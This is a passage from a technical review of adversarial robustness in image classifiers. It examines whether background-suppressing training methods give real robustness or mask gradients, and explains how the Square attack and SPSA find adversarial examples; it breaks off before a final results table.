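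The true reduction is probably smaller. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that robustness to gradient-based attacks is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. By that rule, a network that receives a quarter of the pixels withstands twice the budget rather than four times. This would happen if the gradient at each remaining pixel doubled.

In object classification, masks helped adversarially trained networks far more than ordinary ones. This may be because a moderate reduction in the attack budget noticeably improves accuracy only if the network was already close to withstanding the attack. For ResNet-18, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raises accuracy under attack by 0.04 points after ordinary training and by 21 points after adversarial training. Some of the gain from masking has a different source, however, since masking also raised the adversarially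 trained object classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 61.51% to 72.92%.

Vaishnavi and colleagues didn't attack the unmasked classifiers by changing only the object's pixels, a useful control that would have measured how much of those classifiers' weakness lay in the background.

### Penalising the gradient

Without masks at test time, the network itself has to learn to have small gradients. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the squared gradient of the loss at every pixel, on both the object and the background. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST (a set of letters), and house numbers from street photographs.

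The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made on other networks. At large budgets they generally did better than networks adversarially trained with FGSM. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients, and those examples fooled all the other networks equally well.

That vulnerability is bad for robustness, but it is evidence against gradient masking, because masked gradients produce poor adversarial examples and these gradients produced unusually good ones. Defensive distillation gave the opposite result in the same experiments. On two of the three datasets, the "adversarial" images made with a distilled network's gradients were usually identical to the originals.

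A study with 11 people gives a further hint that the penalty changed what the networks respond to. Ross and Doshi-Velez used an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts until the network classifies an image of one digit as another chosen digit. People agreed with the new classification 16.4% of the time when the attack targeted a penalised network and 2.0% when it targeted an ordinary one. Fooling the penalised network more often required making the image look like the other digit.

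Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether the pattern of the gradient matters as well as its size. They trained large networks on CIFAR-10 with two extra terms in the loss. One shrank the gradient of the true class's logit, and the other aligned that gradient with a target map. To make the best maps, they took gradients from an adversarially trained network, averaged them over 50 noisy copies of each picture and set the small values to zero. These are the results under 40-step PGD at 8/255:

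| Extra term in training | Unattacked accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.00% | 0.01% |
| Smaller gradients only | 85.41% | 2.51% |
| Maps from an adversarially trained network | 85.69% | 14.25% |
| The same maps with their pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 1.84% |

On MNIST, shuffling more of each map's pixels made the networks' gradients smaller but the networks less robust, so the pattern clearly matters, not just the size. But maps from an ordinary network were no more useful than shuffled ones. The useful maps already contained the results of adversarial training, so the experiment does not show that concentrating the gradient on the object is enough. With other settings, Noack and colleagues reached 18.78% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on unattacked pictures fell. An adversarially trained network with slightly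 lower unattacked accuracy kept 38.4% under attack.

Liu and colleagues' method is the closest of the three to background suppression. During training, it computes a map of the important parts of each picture and applies a gradient penalty only where the map's value is below a threshold. A second penalty reduces the gradients of all the logits everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 90.1% accurate on unattacked pictures and 57.6% accurate under PGD at 8/255. For adversarial training, they report 87.0% and 46.1%.

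The 57.6% that Liu and colleagues report is above the RobustBench average of 53.4%, even though their method adds only random noise to the training images. However, they used only seven steps of PGD, while the RobustBench average comes from AutoAttack. They also remark that gradient-penalised models seem vulnerable to white-box attacks, which is hard to reconcile with such a high score. A weak attack would explain the result as well as a robust network would.

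### Background handling on top of adversarial training

Some methods that keep adversarial training but change how it treats the background have been tested with AutoAttack. Gradient masking is less of a worry for these methods, but it is harder to tell how much of their robustness comes from how they treat the background.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) starts from UIAT, a variant of adversarial training. UIAT trains the network to produce similar logits for an adversarial example and its *inverse* adversarial example, a picture changed slightly to make the network more confident of the true class. Heatmaps suggested that much of the extra confidence came from the background, so UIAT was teaching the network to rely on the background.

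Their method, DHAT, first estimates what the background contributes. It blanks out the parts of the inverse example that a heatmap marks as important and runs the rest through the network. It then makes two corrections:

- It subtracts the background's logits from those of the inverse example before the comparison. If a picture of a cow in a field gives "cow" a logit of 9 and the field alone gives it 3, the target becomes 6.
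- It adds a term to the loss that rewards the network if the logits for the inverse example are not simply a multiple of those for the background.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.35% without either correction, 49.47% with the first, 49.73% with the second and 50.25% with both, so handling the background added 1.9 percentage points in this comparison. With a larger network, DHAT outperformed UIAT by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and, at 4/255, by 1.5 points on ImageNet. The corrections also reduced the gap in robustness between training and test pictures from 3.84 points to 0.81, so their main effect may be to reduce overfitting. "Background" here means whatever the heatmap marks as unimportant, which may not be the real background.

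Redgrave and Czajka changed the training attack. In their method, SIP-AT, the attack may alter only the pixels outside a map of important regions. The object keeps its fine detail, and the network learns to withstand changes elsewhere. At test time, AutoAttack can change every pixel. The accuracies at 8/255 were mixed:

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | SIP-AT with computed maps | SIP-AT with human-made outlines |
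|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 28.40% | 35.10% | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 45.52% | 36.50% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.76% | 11.79% | – |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 17.23% | 13.00% | – |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 4.59% | 1.64% | 5.04% |
| Bird species, DenseNet-121 | 5.68% | 1.69% | 6.70% |

The one large gain, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, is weak evidence that the background matters. An earlier method, PART, does nearly the opposite by reducing the training attack's budget outside the important regions, and it reached 34.89% in the same test. The baseline of 28.40% is also low. In the comparisons by Zhang, Weng and colleagues, every variant of adversarial training kept at least 44% at this budget, even on VGG-16, an older design.

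The bird networks trained with human-made outlines are more informative, because the training attack changed only the true background. ResNet-50's accuracy against an attack at 1/255 was 0.15% after ordinary training and 42.65% after SIP-AT, even though this attack could change the bird as well. Learning to withstand changes to the background evidently also helped the network withstand changes to the bird.

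A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. A filter that becomes less sensitive to fine texture in the leaves also becomes less sensitive to it in the feathers. Background-suppressing training could therefore shrink the object's part of the gradient too, and give more protection than the first-order split suggests. But SIP-AT achieved this with adversarial examples, and a penalty applied only to unattacked pictures may not have the same effect.

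### Robust networks that rely on the background

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often rely on the background more than ordinary ones do. They examined twenty ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with ℓ2 attacks and ten with ℓ∞ attacks. If background reliance were a main cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it.

One test placed objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures reliance on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger drop than ordinary networks. In relative terms, one ℓ2 ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger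 accuracy gap than ordinary networks between birds on typical and untypical backgrounds. The evidence that these networks rely more on the background is strong for ℓ2 training and close to even for ℓ∞.

These results are compatible with the first-order calculation, because swapping a background can change its pixel values far more than an attack can. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 2,000 background values a weight of 0.001. A swap that moves every value by 0.5 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 1, while an attack at 8/255 shifts it by only about 0.06. A network can therefore depend heavily on the background even though attacking the background has little effect. The reverse is also possible, so a good score on swapped backgrounds is poor evidence that the background gradient is small.

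*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), helps explain which pixels a robust network uses. Researchers had noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks are sparse, meaning close to zero at most pixels and concentrated on a few. Lunk and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and a close relative of adversarial training. They proved that, in the limit where the network and the dataset grow and the budget shrinks towards zero, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average size of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks, this size is the ℓ1 norm, the same quantity as in the first-order estimate.

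Minimising an ℓ1 norm produces sparsity. Suppose one pixel differs between two classes by 0.5 and another by 0.1, and the classifier needs a score difference of 1. It can get this with a weight of 2 on the first pixel alone or 10 on the second alone. Any mixture has a total weight above 2, so the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm ignores the second pixel. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm uses both, with weights of about 1.92 and 0.38. Consistent with the theory, experiments on much deeper networks found that adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser, while training with ℓ2 attacks did not increase sparsity.

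The ℓ1 norm treats object and background pixels alike. Adversarial training reduces the total over both and can keep weight on whichever pixels provide the most evidence per unit of weight, whether they are in the object or the background. For example, Redgrave and Czajka computed maps of important regions from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. On bird photographs, the maps included regions outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder.

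## How the same training could mask gradients

A training method that adds a penalty to the loss lowers a value computed at the training images. A network can lower that value by depending less on the background, or by becoming flat at those images while still reacting to changes a short distance away. In the second case, PGD may fail to find adversarial examples that still exist.

Researchers have documented four ways that training can mask gradients, mostly in networks whose training had nothing to do with backgrounds. The idea that these also apply to background suppression is an inference from similar formulas, and in places the formulas differ enough to weaken it.

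### Penalising the signal that attacks use

A network's gradients and heatmaps can change a great deal while its predictions barely change. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned trained classifiers such as VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to produce radically different heatmaps without hurting their accuracy. This worked for LRP (the kind of heatmap ISNet uses), Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps. The changes held across the whole validation set and carried over to other heatmap methods.

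*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) gives the general form of the loss that such manipulation minimises:

α · (fooling loss) + (1 − α) · (difference from the original network's outputs)

The ISNet loss has almost the same form:

P · (heatmap loss) + (1 − P) · (classification loss)

Heo and colleagues wanted to change the heatmaps without changing the predictions, while ISNet's inventors wanted the heatmaps to change because the predictions no longer depended on the background. Either loss can be low in either case.

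This freedom exists because training pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a linear model that has d inputs, of which only the first is ever nonzero in the data. Training sets the first weight correctly but leaves the others at their random starting values, because they don't affect predictions on the data. Those predictions are perfect, yet an attacker who moves each unused input by ε causes a loss that grows with the square of d.

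A nonlinear network's loss can also be flat at a picture and steep nearby. Suppose that changing a background pixel by δ adds 0.1 · max(0, |δ| − 0.01) to the loss. At the original picture the slope is zero, so a gradient penalty there is zero too. At the edge of an 8/255 perturbation budget, each such pixel adds about 0.002. A thousand of them add 2.1, enough to cut the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.11. PGD started at the original picture doesn't change any of these pixels because their gradients are zero. If it starts from a random point within the budget, about two thirds of the pixels start where the slope is nonzero, and the attack succeeds. A wider flat region with a steeper edge would be harder to escape.

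Bassi and colleagues designed ISNet's heatmap loss to block several ways of lowering it without ignoring the background. They divide background relevance by the object's relevance, use a heatmap for every class, and keep the object's total relevance within a preset range. The range stops a network from lowering the ratio by inflating the object's relevance and prevents heatmaps that are zero everywhere.

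These safeguards all apply to heatmaps computed on the training pictures, and none of them measures what happens elsewhere in the perturbation budget. Bassi and colleagues describe the effect of a background gradient penalty as *local* invariance, though they note that networks trained this way also ignored misleading backgrounds in new pictures.

Bassi and colleagues report that GAIN, a background-suppressing training method that optimises Grad-CAM heatmaps, can produce spurious heatmaps that show a clean background while the background still influences the output. On dog photographs with added shapes, a classifier trained with an extended version of GAIN had an F1 score of 0.935 when the shapes matched the breeds and 0.100 when they pointed to the wrong breed. An ordinary classifier scored 0.926 and 0.071.

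A misleading heatmap doesn't necessarily impede an attack, however. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on all the logits together:

∇L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∇zₖ

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Adding the same function of the picture to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the probabilities or the loss gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret made this point about gradient heatmaps in 2021. Training could therefore make one class's heatmap cleaner while leaving the network as easy to attack as before.

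If the gradients of all the logits are zero at a background pixel, the loss gradient is zero there too. ISNet's penalty covers every class, so it constrains the loss gradient an attacker uses much more tightly than a penalty on one heatmap does. This makes it more likely to produce real robustness, but also more likely to mask gradients if the network is flat only at the training pictures. ISNet's score did not drop when the shapes changed in the shape experiments, which counts in its favour. But those experiments didn't search for the worst small perturbation, so they can't exclude masking.

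### Selecting the top k

Top-GAP calculates each logit from the k highest values in a map. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) describes a defence that uses a similar operation and is meant to destroy the gradient. It replaces a network's ReLU units with a function that keeps the k largest values in an entire layer and sets the others to zero. In the paper's most robust networks, k was 10% of the layer's size.

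This function, k-WTA for short, makes the output jump. For example, if k = 1 and two units have values 3.00 and 2.99, k-WTA keeps only the first. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first unit's value by +1 and the second's by −1. It then receives +3.00. If a tiny change to the picture swaps the two values, k-WTA keeps only the second unit, and the next layer receives −3.00. In a deep network, one such swap can cause many more in later layers.

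Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer with random initial weights, even small changes to the input are very likely to change which units stay active. They also argued that the jumps are much sparser when the weights change instead of the input, which would explain why the networks can still be trained. Earlier attackers had beaten step functions by replacing them with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Xiao and colleagues expected that to fail here because the approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer.

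In the k-WTA paper's tests on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy and the k-WTA version to 13.1%. With adversarial training, the two models kept 43.6% and 50.7%. The paper's black-box test was a transfer attack, which *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) criticises as weak because the attacker did not adapt it to the defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports how the defence failed. The researchers first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They found the reason by plotting the loss near an image. It repeatedly stayed roughly constant over a very small distance and then jumped to a new level, all within a 0.1% change in the input. The gradient was accurate on each flat stretch but carried no information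 about the next one.

They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture, with noise of about the same size as the perturbation budget. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall trend. After 100 steps in the averaged direction, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained k-WTA network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had made adversarial training far less effective because PGD could not reliably find adversarial examples during training either, so the network had little chance to learn from them.

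Top-GAP's selection step cannot cause these jumps. It gives every selected value the same weight, 1/k, and two positions have equal values at the moment they swap places, so the swap doesn't change the logit. In the example with 3.00 and 2.99, the top-1 mean is 3.00 before and after the swap. If no value in a map changes by more than c, the mean of the k highest values changes by no more than c. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that max pooling, which is Top-GAP with k = 1, is continuous, unlike k-WTA.

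The top-k mean does limit what an attacker can learn from the gradient, though, because at any moment the gradient reaches only k positions in each class's map. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the "dog" logit of a cat picture, again with k = 1. Position A has the value 3.0, and permitted changes can raise it to 3.2. Position B has the value 2.9, and permitted changes to a different set of pixels can raise it to 4.9. The gradient is zero at B's pixels, so PGD raises A to 3.2 and stops, even though a search that tried changing B's pixels could reach 4.9.

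Several things make this less severe in a real network. Nieradzik and colleagues used k values of 64 or more, so the gradient reaches many positions. Neighbouring positions also share pixels, so attacking one often alters the other. Random starting points can bring new positions into the top k. PGD still easily breaks VGG networks after ordinary training, even though their max-pooling layers also pass the gradient only to the largest values. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to produce much apparent robustness.

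Nieradzik and colleagues say that their method sets the gradient at background positions in the final map "to almost zero", and that this affects all the earlier layers through the chain rule. They use this to explain why the background matters less, but an attacker's program would encounter the same small gradients. The small gradient reflects real robustness if no permitted change can bring those positions into the top k, or if their entry barely affects the logit. If a permitted change can bring them in with high values, the small gradient masks a weakness.

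The ℓ1 term can affect which of these happens, because it pushes the unselected values towards zero. A position at 0.1 must increase much more to be selected than one at 2.9. But the term is applied only to training pictures, so it doesn't ensure that the values stay low after an attacker changes a picture.

### Penalising the size of the output

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed *logit pairing* and *logit squeezing* in 2018. Pairing adds a penalty on the difference between the logits of two pictures. In adversarial logit pairing, these are a picture and an adversarial example made from it. In clean logit pairing, they are two unattacked pictures, usually of different things. Squeezing adds a penalty on the size of the logits:

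L = cross-entropy + λ · ‖z‖

The clean versions were attractive because they needed no adversarial examples and so cost little more than ordinary training.

Other researchers broke these defences the same year. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet, under attacks designed to force a particular wrong answer. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced it to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing only made adversarial examples harder to find and did not remove them. They concluded that adversarial logit pairing might provide some robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

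Showing this took a lot of computing. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a single run of PGD left 70.6% accuracy for the network trained with logit squeezing and 62.4% for the one trained with clean logit pairing. After 10,000 runs from different random starting points, accuracy fell to 5.0% and 4.1%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, 100 runs reduced the accuracy of the network trained with logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7%.

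Small logits alone don't defeat PGD, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when the whole gradient is multiplied by 0.1. The need for so many restarts suggests that the penalty changed the shape of the loss, leaving many places where a run could get stuck before it reached an adversarial example.

Top-GAP's ℓ1 term resembles logit squeezing because it penalises the maps from which the network calculates its logits. For a map with N positions, the two are related by:

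|logit| ≤ (N / k) · (average absolute value in the map)

Reducing the values in the map therefore lowers the maximum possible logit. In the earlier example with 4 by 4 positions, the penalty stopped the selected values from growing once the true class reached a probability of about 0.81. Ordinary training has no such stopping point, and Ma and colleagues measured an average confidence of 98.11% in an ordinary ResNet-10.

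How strongly the ℓ1 term limits the logits depends on k. To raise a logit by 1, a network can raise each of the k selected values by 1. Suppose the training program averages the ℓ1 norm over all positions in all ten maps of a ten-class network, and each map has 56 by 56 positions. With λ = 1, the increase adds 0.002 to the penalty when k = 64 and 0.065 when k = 2,048. At k = 64, the ℓ1 term limits the logits very weakly, and most of its effect falls on the unselected positions. The limit would be stronger if the program averaged over fewer values.

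The similarity to logit squeezing is therefore a reason to test Top-GAP carefully, but it isn't evidence that Top-GAP masks gradients. If the ℓ1 term makes PGD get stuck as logit squeezing did, accuracy should keep falling as the attacker adds steps and restarts.

### Flattening the loss only near the data

Ma and colleagues developed SOAR, short for second-order adversarial regularisation, as an alternative to adversarial training. Its starting point is the first-order estimate that an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁. SOAR adds a second-order term for the way the gradient itself changes:

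L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training penalises an upper bound on how much this approximation can rise within the budget, so the penalty should detect some steepness that a plain gradient penalty would miss.

The outcome depended heavily on where the program calculated the penalty. These are the results for a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The transferred attacks came from a separate, ordinarily trained ResNet-10:

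| Point at which training calculates the penalty | Unattacked accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under transferred PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training picture | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| A random point nearby | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| A one-step adversarial example | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

An attacker with full access to the network in the top row lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but adversarial examples made using a different network fooled it almost every time.

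Ma and colleagues explain the failure with a two-class linear classifier. If the classifier has weights w and gives the true class probability p, the size of the loss gradient is (1 − p)‖w‖, and the second derivatives are proportional to p(1 − p). Both approach zero as p approaches 1, whatever the size of the weights. Training can therefore shrink the penalty toward zero by making the network extremely confident, without reducing its sensitivity to the pixels. The network in the top row had an average confidence of 99.99%.

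Raising p from 0.9 to 0.9999 makes the gradient a thousand times smaller, which wouldn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. But in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of a wrong class rounds to exactly zero when its logit is a little over 100 below the winner's. If this happens to every wrong class, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Ma and colleagues found nonzero gradients at an average of 1,043 of 3,072 pixel values in the masked network, compared with all 3,072 in an adversarially trained network.

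SOAR uses the version in the bottom row, which calculates the penalty at a point where the network is less confident. Its average confidence was 97.71%, and 3,069 of its gradient values were nonzero. It was also more accurate under PGD-20 than an adversarially trained ResNet-10, whose accuracy was 42.86%. SOAR's accuracy was still 54.69% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 54.20% with 50 restarts.

The advantage disappeared when Ma and colleagues ran the separate parts of AutoAttack. One of these is a form of PGD that follows differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss:

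| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training | SOAR, adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 41.57% | 53.40% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on logit differences | 38.99% | 18.25% |
| Square attack (gradient-free) | 47.84% | 35.94% |
| SimBA (gradient-free) | 47.27% | 68.57% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, and that some gradient masking may remain. They argue that masking can't explain all of the robustness, since gradient-free attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. That is reasonable, but the gradient-free figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and attacks using a better loss reduced accuracy well below them. The adopted version of SOAR had also passed the transfer test and the check that counts nonzero gradients.

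Some background penalties can't disappear the way SOAR's did. The penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez uses the gradient of the sum of all the log-probabilities. For the two-class classifier, that gradient has size |1 − 2p| · ‖w‖. At p = 0.9999 it is almost exactly ‖w‖, while the loss gradient is one ten-thousandth of ‖w‖, so extreme confidence doesn't make this penalty vanish. ISNet's heatmaps start from the logits, before softmax, so confidence doesn't make them vanish either.

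A penalty on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has no such protection. Ross and Doshi-Velez used one in their later work on robustness, but the strong adversarial examples they obtained from the penalised networks suggest that masking was not a serious problem there. These differences follow from the formulas and rule out only one cause of masking. A network could still be flat near its training images for other reasons.

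Very low confidence can also accompany masking. *Label smoothing* lowers the training target for the true class from the usual probability of 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) combined heavy smoothing with single-step adversarial training. In its most extreme setting, the target was 0.25 for the true class and about 0.083 for each of the other nine. A network can match that target with a gap of only 1.1 between the true class's logit and each of the others, so heavy smoothing limits the logits much as squeezing does.

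In training, Naseer and colleagues added random noise of up to six times the perturbation budget to each picture, took one FGSM step and clipped the total change to the budget. The resulting ResNet-18 had about 0% accuracy under PGD-20 without smoothing and about 75% with it. They attribute the difference to gradient masking. They argue that smoothing weakens the gradients and flattens the loss near the training data, but that adversarial examples remain farther away.

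Neither single-step training nor smoothing was enough by itself to cause the masking seen in these experiments. PGD plainly exposed the weakness of networks trained with single steps but no smoothing. When training used ten attack steps instead of one, smoothing had a much smaller masking effect. However, single-step training can cause masking without smoothing, as Tramèr and colleagues found in Inception v3.

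Naseer and colleagues also examined published defences that use heavy smoothing. These defences generally passed the standard checks for masked gradients but did much worse under a new attack, which uses a second network, free of gradient masking, to guide its search.

Top-GAP's ℓ1 term can also limit confidence, but its training uses no adversarial examples, so the network can't learn a loss surface that defeats a particular one-step attack. Logit squeezing is therefore a closer precedent for Top-GAP than single-step adversarial training is. Single-step training is more relevant to methods that add background suppression to adversarial training, especially if they use a single attack step to save time.

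## How the Square attack works and what it reveals

When a network's loss is flat at a picture and steep nearby, the gradient at that picture doesn't help an attacker, but the network's scores still do. The attacker can change some pixels, send the altered picture to the network (a *query*), and keep the change if the true class's score has fallen relative to another class's. The Square attack does this thousands of times with random square-shaped changes. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it to need few queries. Because it never uses a gradient, it can also expose networks that seem robust only because their gradients are misleading.

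### Random squares, kept when they help

The attack measures its progress by the margin between the true class's score and the runner-up's:

L(x′) = z_y(x′) − max zₖ(x′) over all k ≠ y

PGD tries to raise the training loss, whereas the Square attack tries to lower this margin. Once the margin is negative, the network is wrong. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel (red, green and blue), toss a coin to decide whether to raise all the values by ε or lower them by ε.
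2. Take the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule, and pick a random position for it.
3. For each colour channel, toss a coin and add either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square.
4. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
5. Query the network. Keep the new picture if the margin fell, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

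The attack adds or subtracts 2ε because most values already sit at one edge of the budget. For example, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value of 0.500 can range from 0.469 to 0.531. If a stripe has raised the value to 0.531, subtracting 2ε moves it to 0.469. Adding 2ε would give 0.594, which clipping brings back to 0.531. Each coin toss therefore sets a whole square to the upper or lower limit in that channel, whatever was there before. Andriushchenko and colleagues keep the values at the limits because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie there.

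The schedule depends on a number p, the fraction of the picture that a square covers. For a picture w pixels wide, the side length is the whole number closest to √(p·w²). In a run of 10,000 iterations, p halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. A 32-by-32 picture with p = 0.05 at the start gives these squares:

| From iteration | p | √(p·w²) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
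| 1 | 0.05 | 7.16 | 7 × 7 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 5.06 | 5 × 5 |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 3.58 | 4 × 4 |
| 200 | 0.00625 | 2.53 | 3 × 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.003125 | 1.79 | 2 × 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.0015625 | 1.26 | 1 × 1 |

A 7-by-7 square covers 147 of the picture's 3,072 values. It can go in 26 × 26 positions with eight combinations of signs, which gives 5,408 possible changes. The attack tries about ten of these before it moves on to smaller squares. For the last 8,000 iterations, it changes one pixel at a time.

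Suppose that, with the stripes added, the classifier scores a cat picture 6.0 for "cat" and 4.5 for "dog", a margin of 1.5. If a random square changes the scores to 5.7 and 4.6, the margin falls to 1.1 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square changes them to 5.8 and 4.5, the margin would rise to 1.3, so the attack discards it.

### Why squares and stripes

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each choice contributes by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture. Every version eventually fooled the network on every picture, so the versions differ only in speed:

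| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

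Most of the gain comes from changing a compact block of pixels instead of scattered ones, because of how the first layer of a convolutional network works. This layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A change can affect this sum most when it covers every pixel under the filter. With 36 pixels to change, a 6-by-6 square completely covers 16 positions of a 3-by-3 filter, a 3-by-12 strip covers 10, and a 2-by-18 strip covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, always covers the most positions. This makes squares a sensible guess, but the argument concerns only the largest possible effect on the first layer, so it doesn't show that they are the best shape for a whole network.

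A similar argument supports using one sign per channel, because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If all 49 gradients in a 7-by-7 square are equal and every value changes in the same direction, the 49 equal effects add up. With random signs, most of them cancel, leaving the equivalent of about six.

The resulting attack needed far fewer queries than earlier ones. On three ordinary ImageNet networks, its closest competitor needed 1.8 to 3 times as many on average. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. The results also varied little. Over ten runs with different random numbers, the average for ResNet-50 was 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs.

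### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges if the function is smooth and the random changes have, on average, some component along every direction. The smallest expected gradient over T steps then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the search comes close to a point where the function is flat.

This is a weak guarantee for an attack. The proof leaves out the clipping, and ReLU networks are not smooth. The actual Square attack also violates the condition about directions. For example, if neighbouring pixels in a direction alternate between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, a 2-by-2 square with a single sign covers two of each, so its component along that direction is always zero. Squares with a separate random sign for every value do satisfy the condition, but they needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for the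 actual attack.

Even where the proof applies, it guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the loss is flat, and such a point need not be an adversarial example. This is a serious limitation when gradients are masked, because the loss may already be flat at the original picture, and the guarantee is then met before the search takes a step. The case for using the Square attack on masked networks therefore rests on experiments.

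### Why estimating the gradient is not enough

Some attacks that never ask the network for a gradient still work by following one. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, to attack PixelDefend and other defences. At each step, SPSA draws many random patterns v, each with a +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and measures the margin a small distance c along each pattern in both directions. It then averages the results:

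g = average over v of [ (L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v)) / 2c ] · v

SPSA uses g in place of the gradient, moves the picture to lower the margin, and projects the result back into the budget. Uesato and colleagues set c to 0.01 and used 8,192 patterns per step for up to 100 steps, or up to 819,200 patterns per picture. They call SPSA gradient-free because it does not need an exact gradient, but unlike the Square attack, it estimates one.

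The estimate is useful when the network has no derivative. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that applies JPEG compression to each picture before classifying it. The defended network's accuracy fell to 15% on adversarial examples made on the undefended ImageNet network, and to 0% under SPSA.

For a network that does have gradients, the outcome depends on the distance c. In the staircase example, where each step is 0.01 wide, the pixel starts at 0.495. With c = 0.001, both measurements fall on the same step, so the estimated slope is zero, like the exact one. With c = 0.01, the measurements fall two steps apart and the estimate is 1, the slope of the underlying smooth loss. A finite difference can therefore average out irregularities much narrower than c. When they are wider, an attack that follows the estimate will stop at the nearest local maximum, as PGD does.

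Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that SPSA, like PGD, often got stuck on networks trained with logit squeezing and clean logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had described pairing on unattacked pictures as competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran the Square attack on the same networks, with up to 20,000 queries per picture. They also ran Bandits, another attack that estimates gradients. These are the accuracies that remained:

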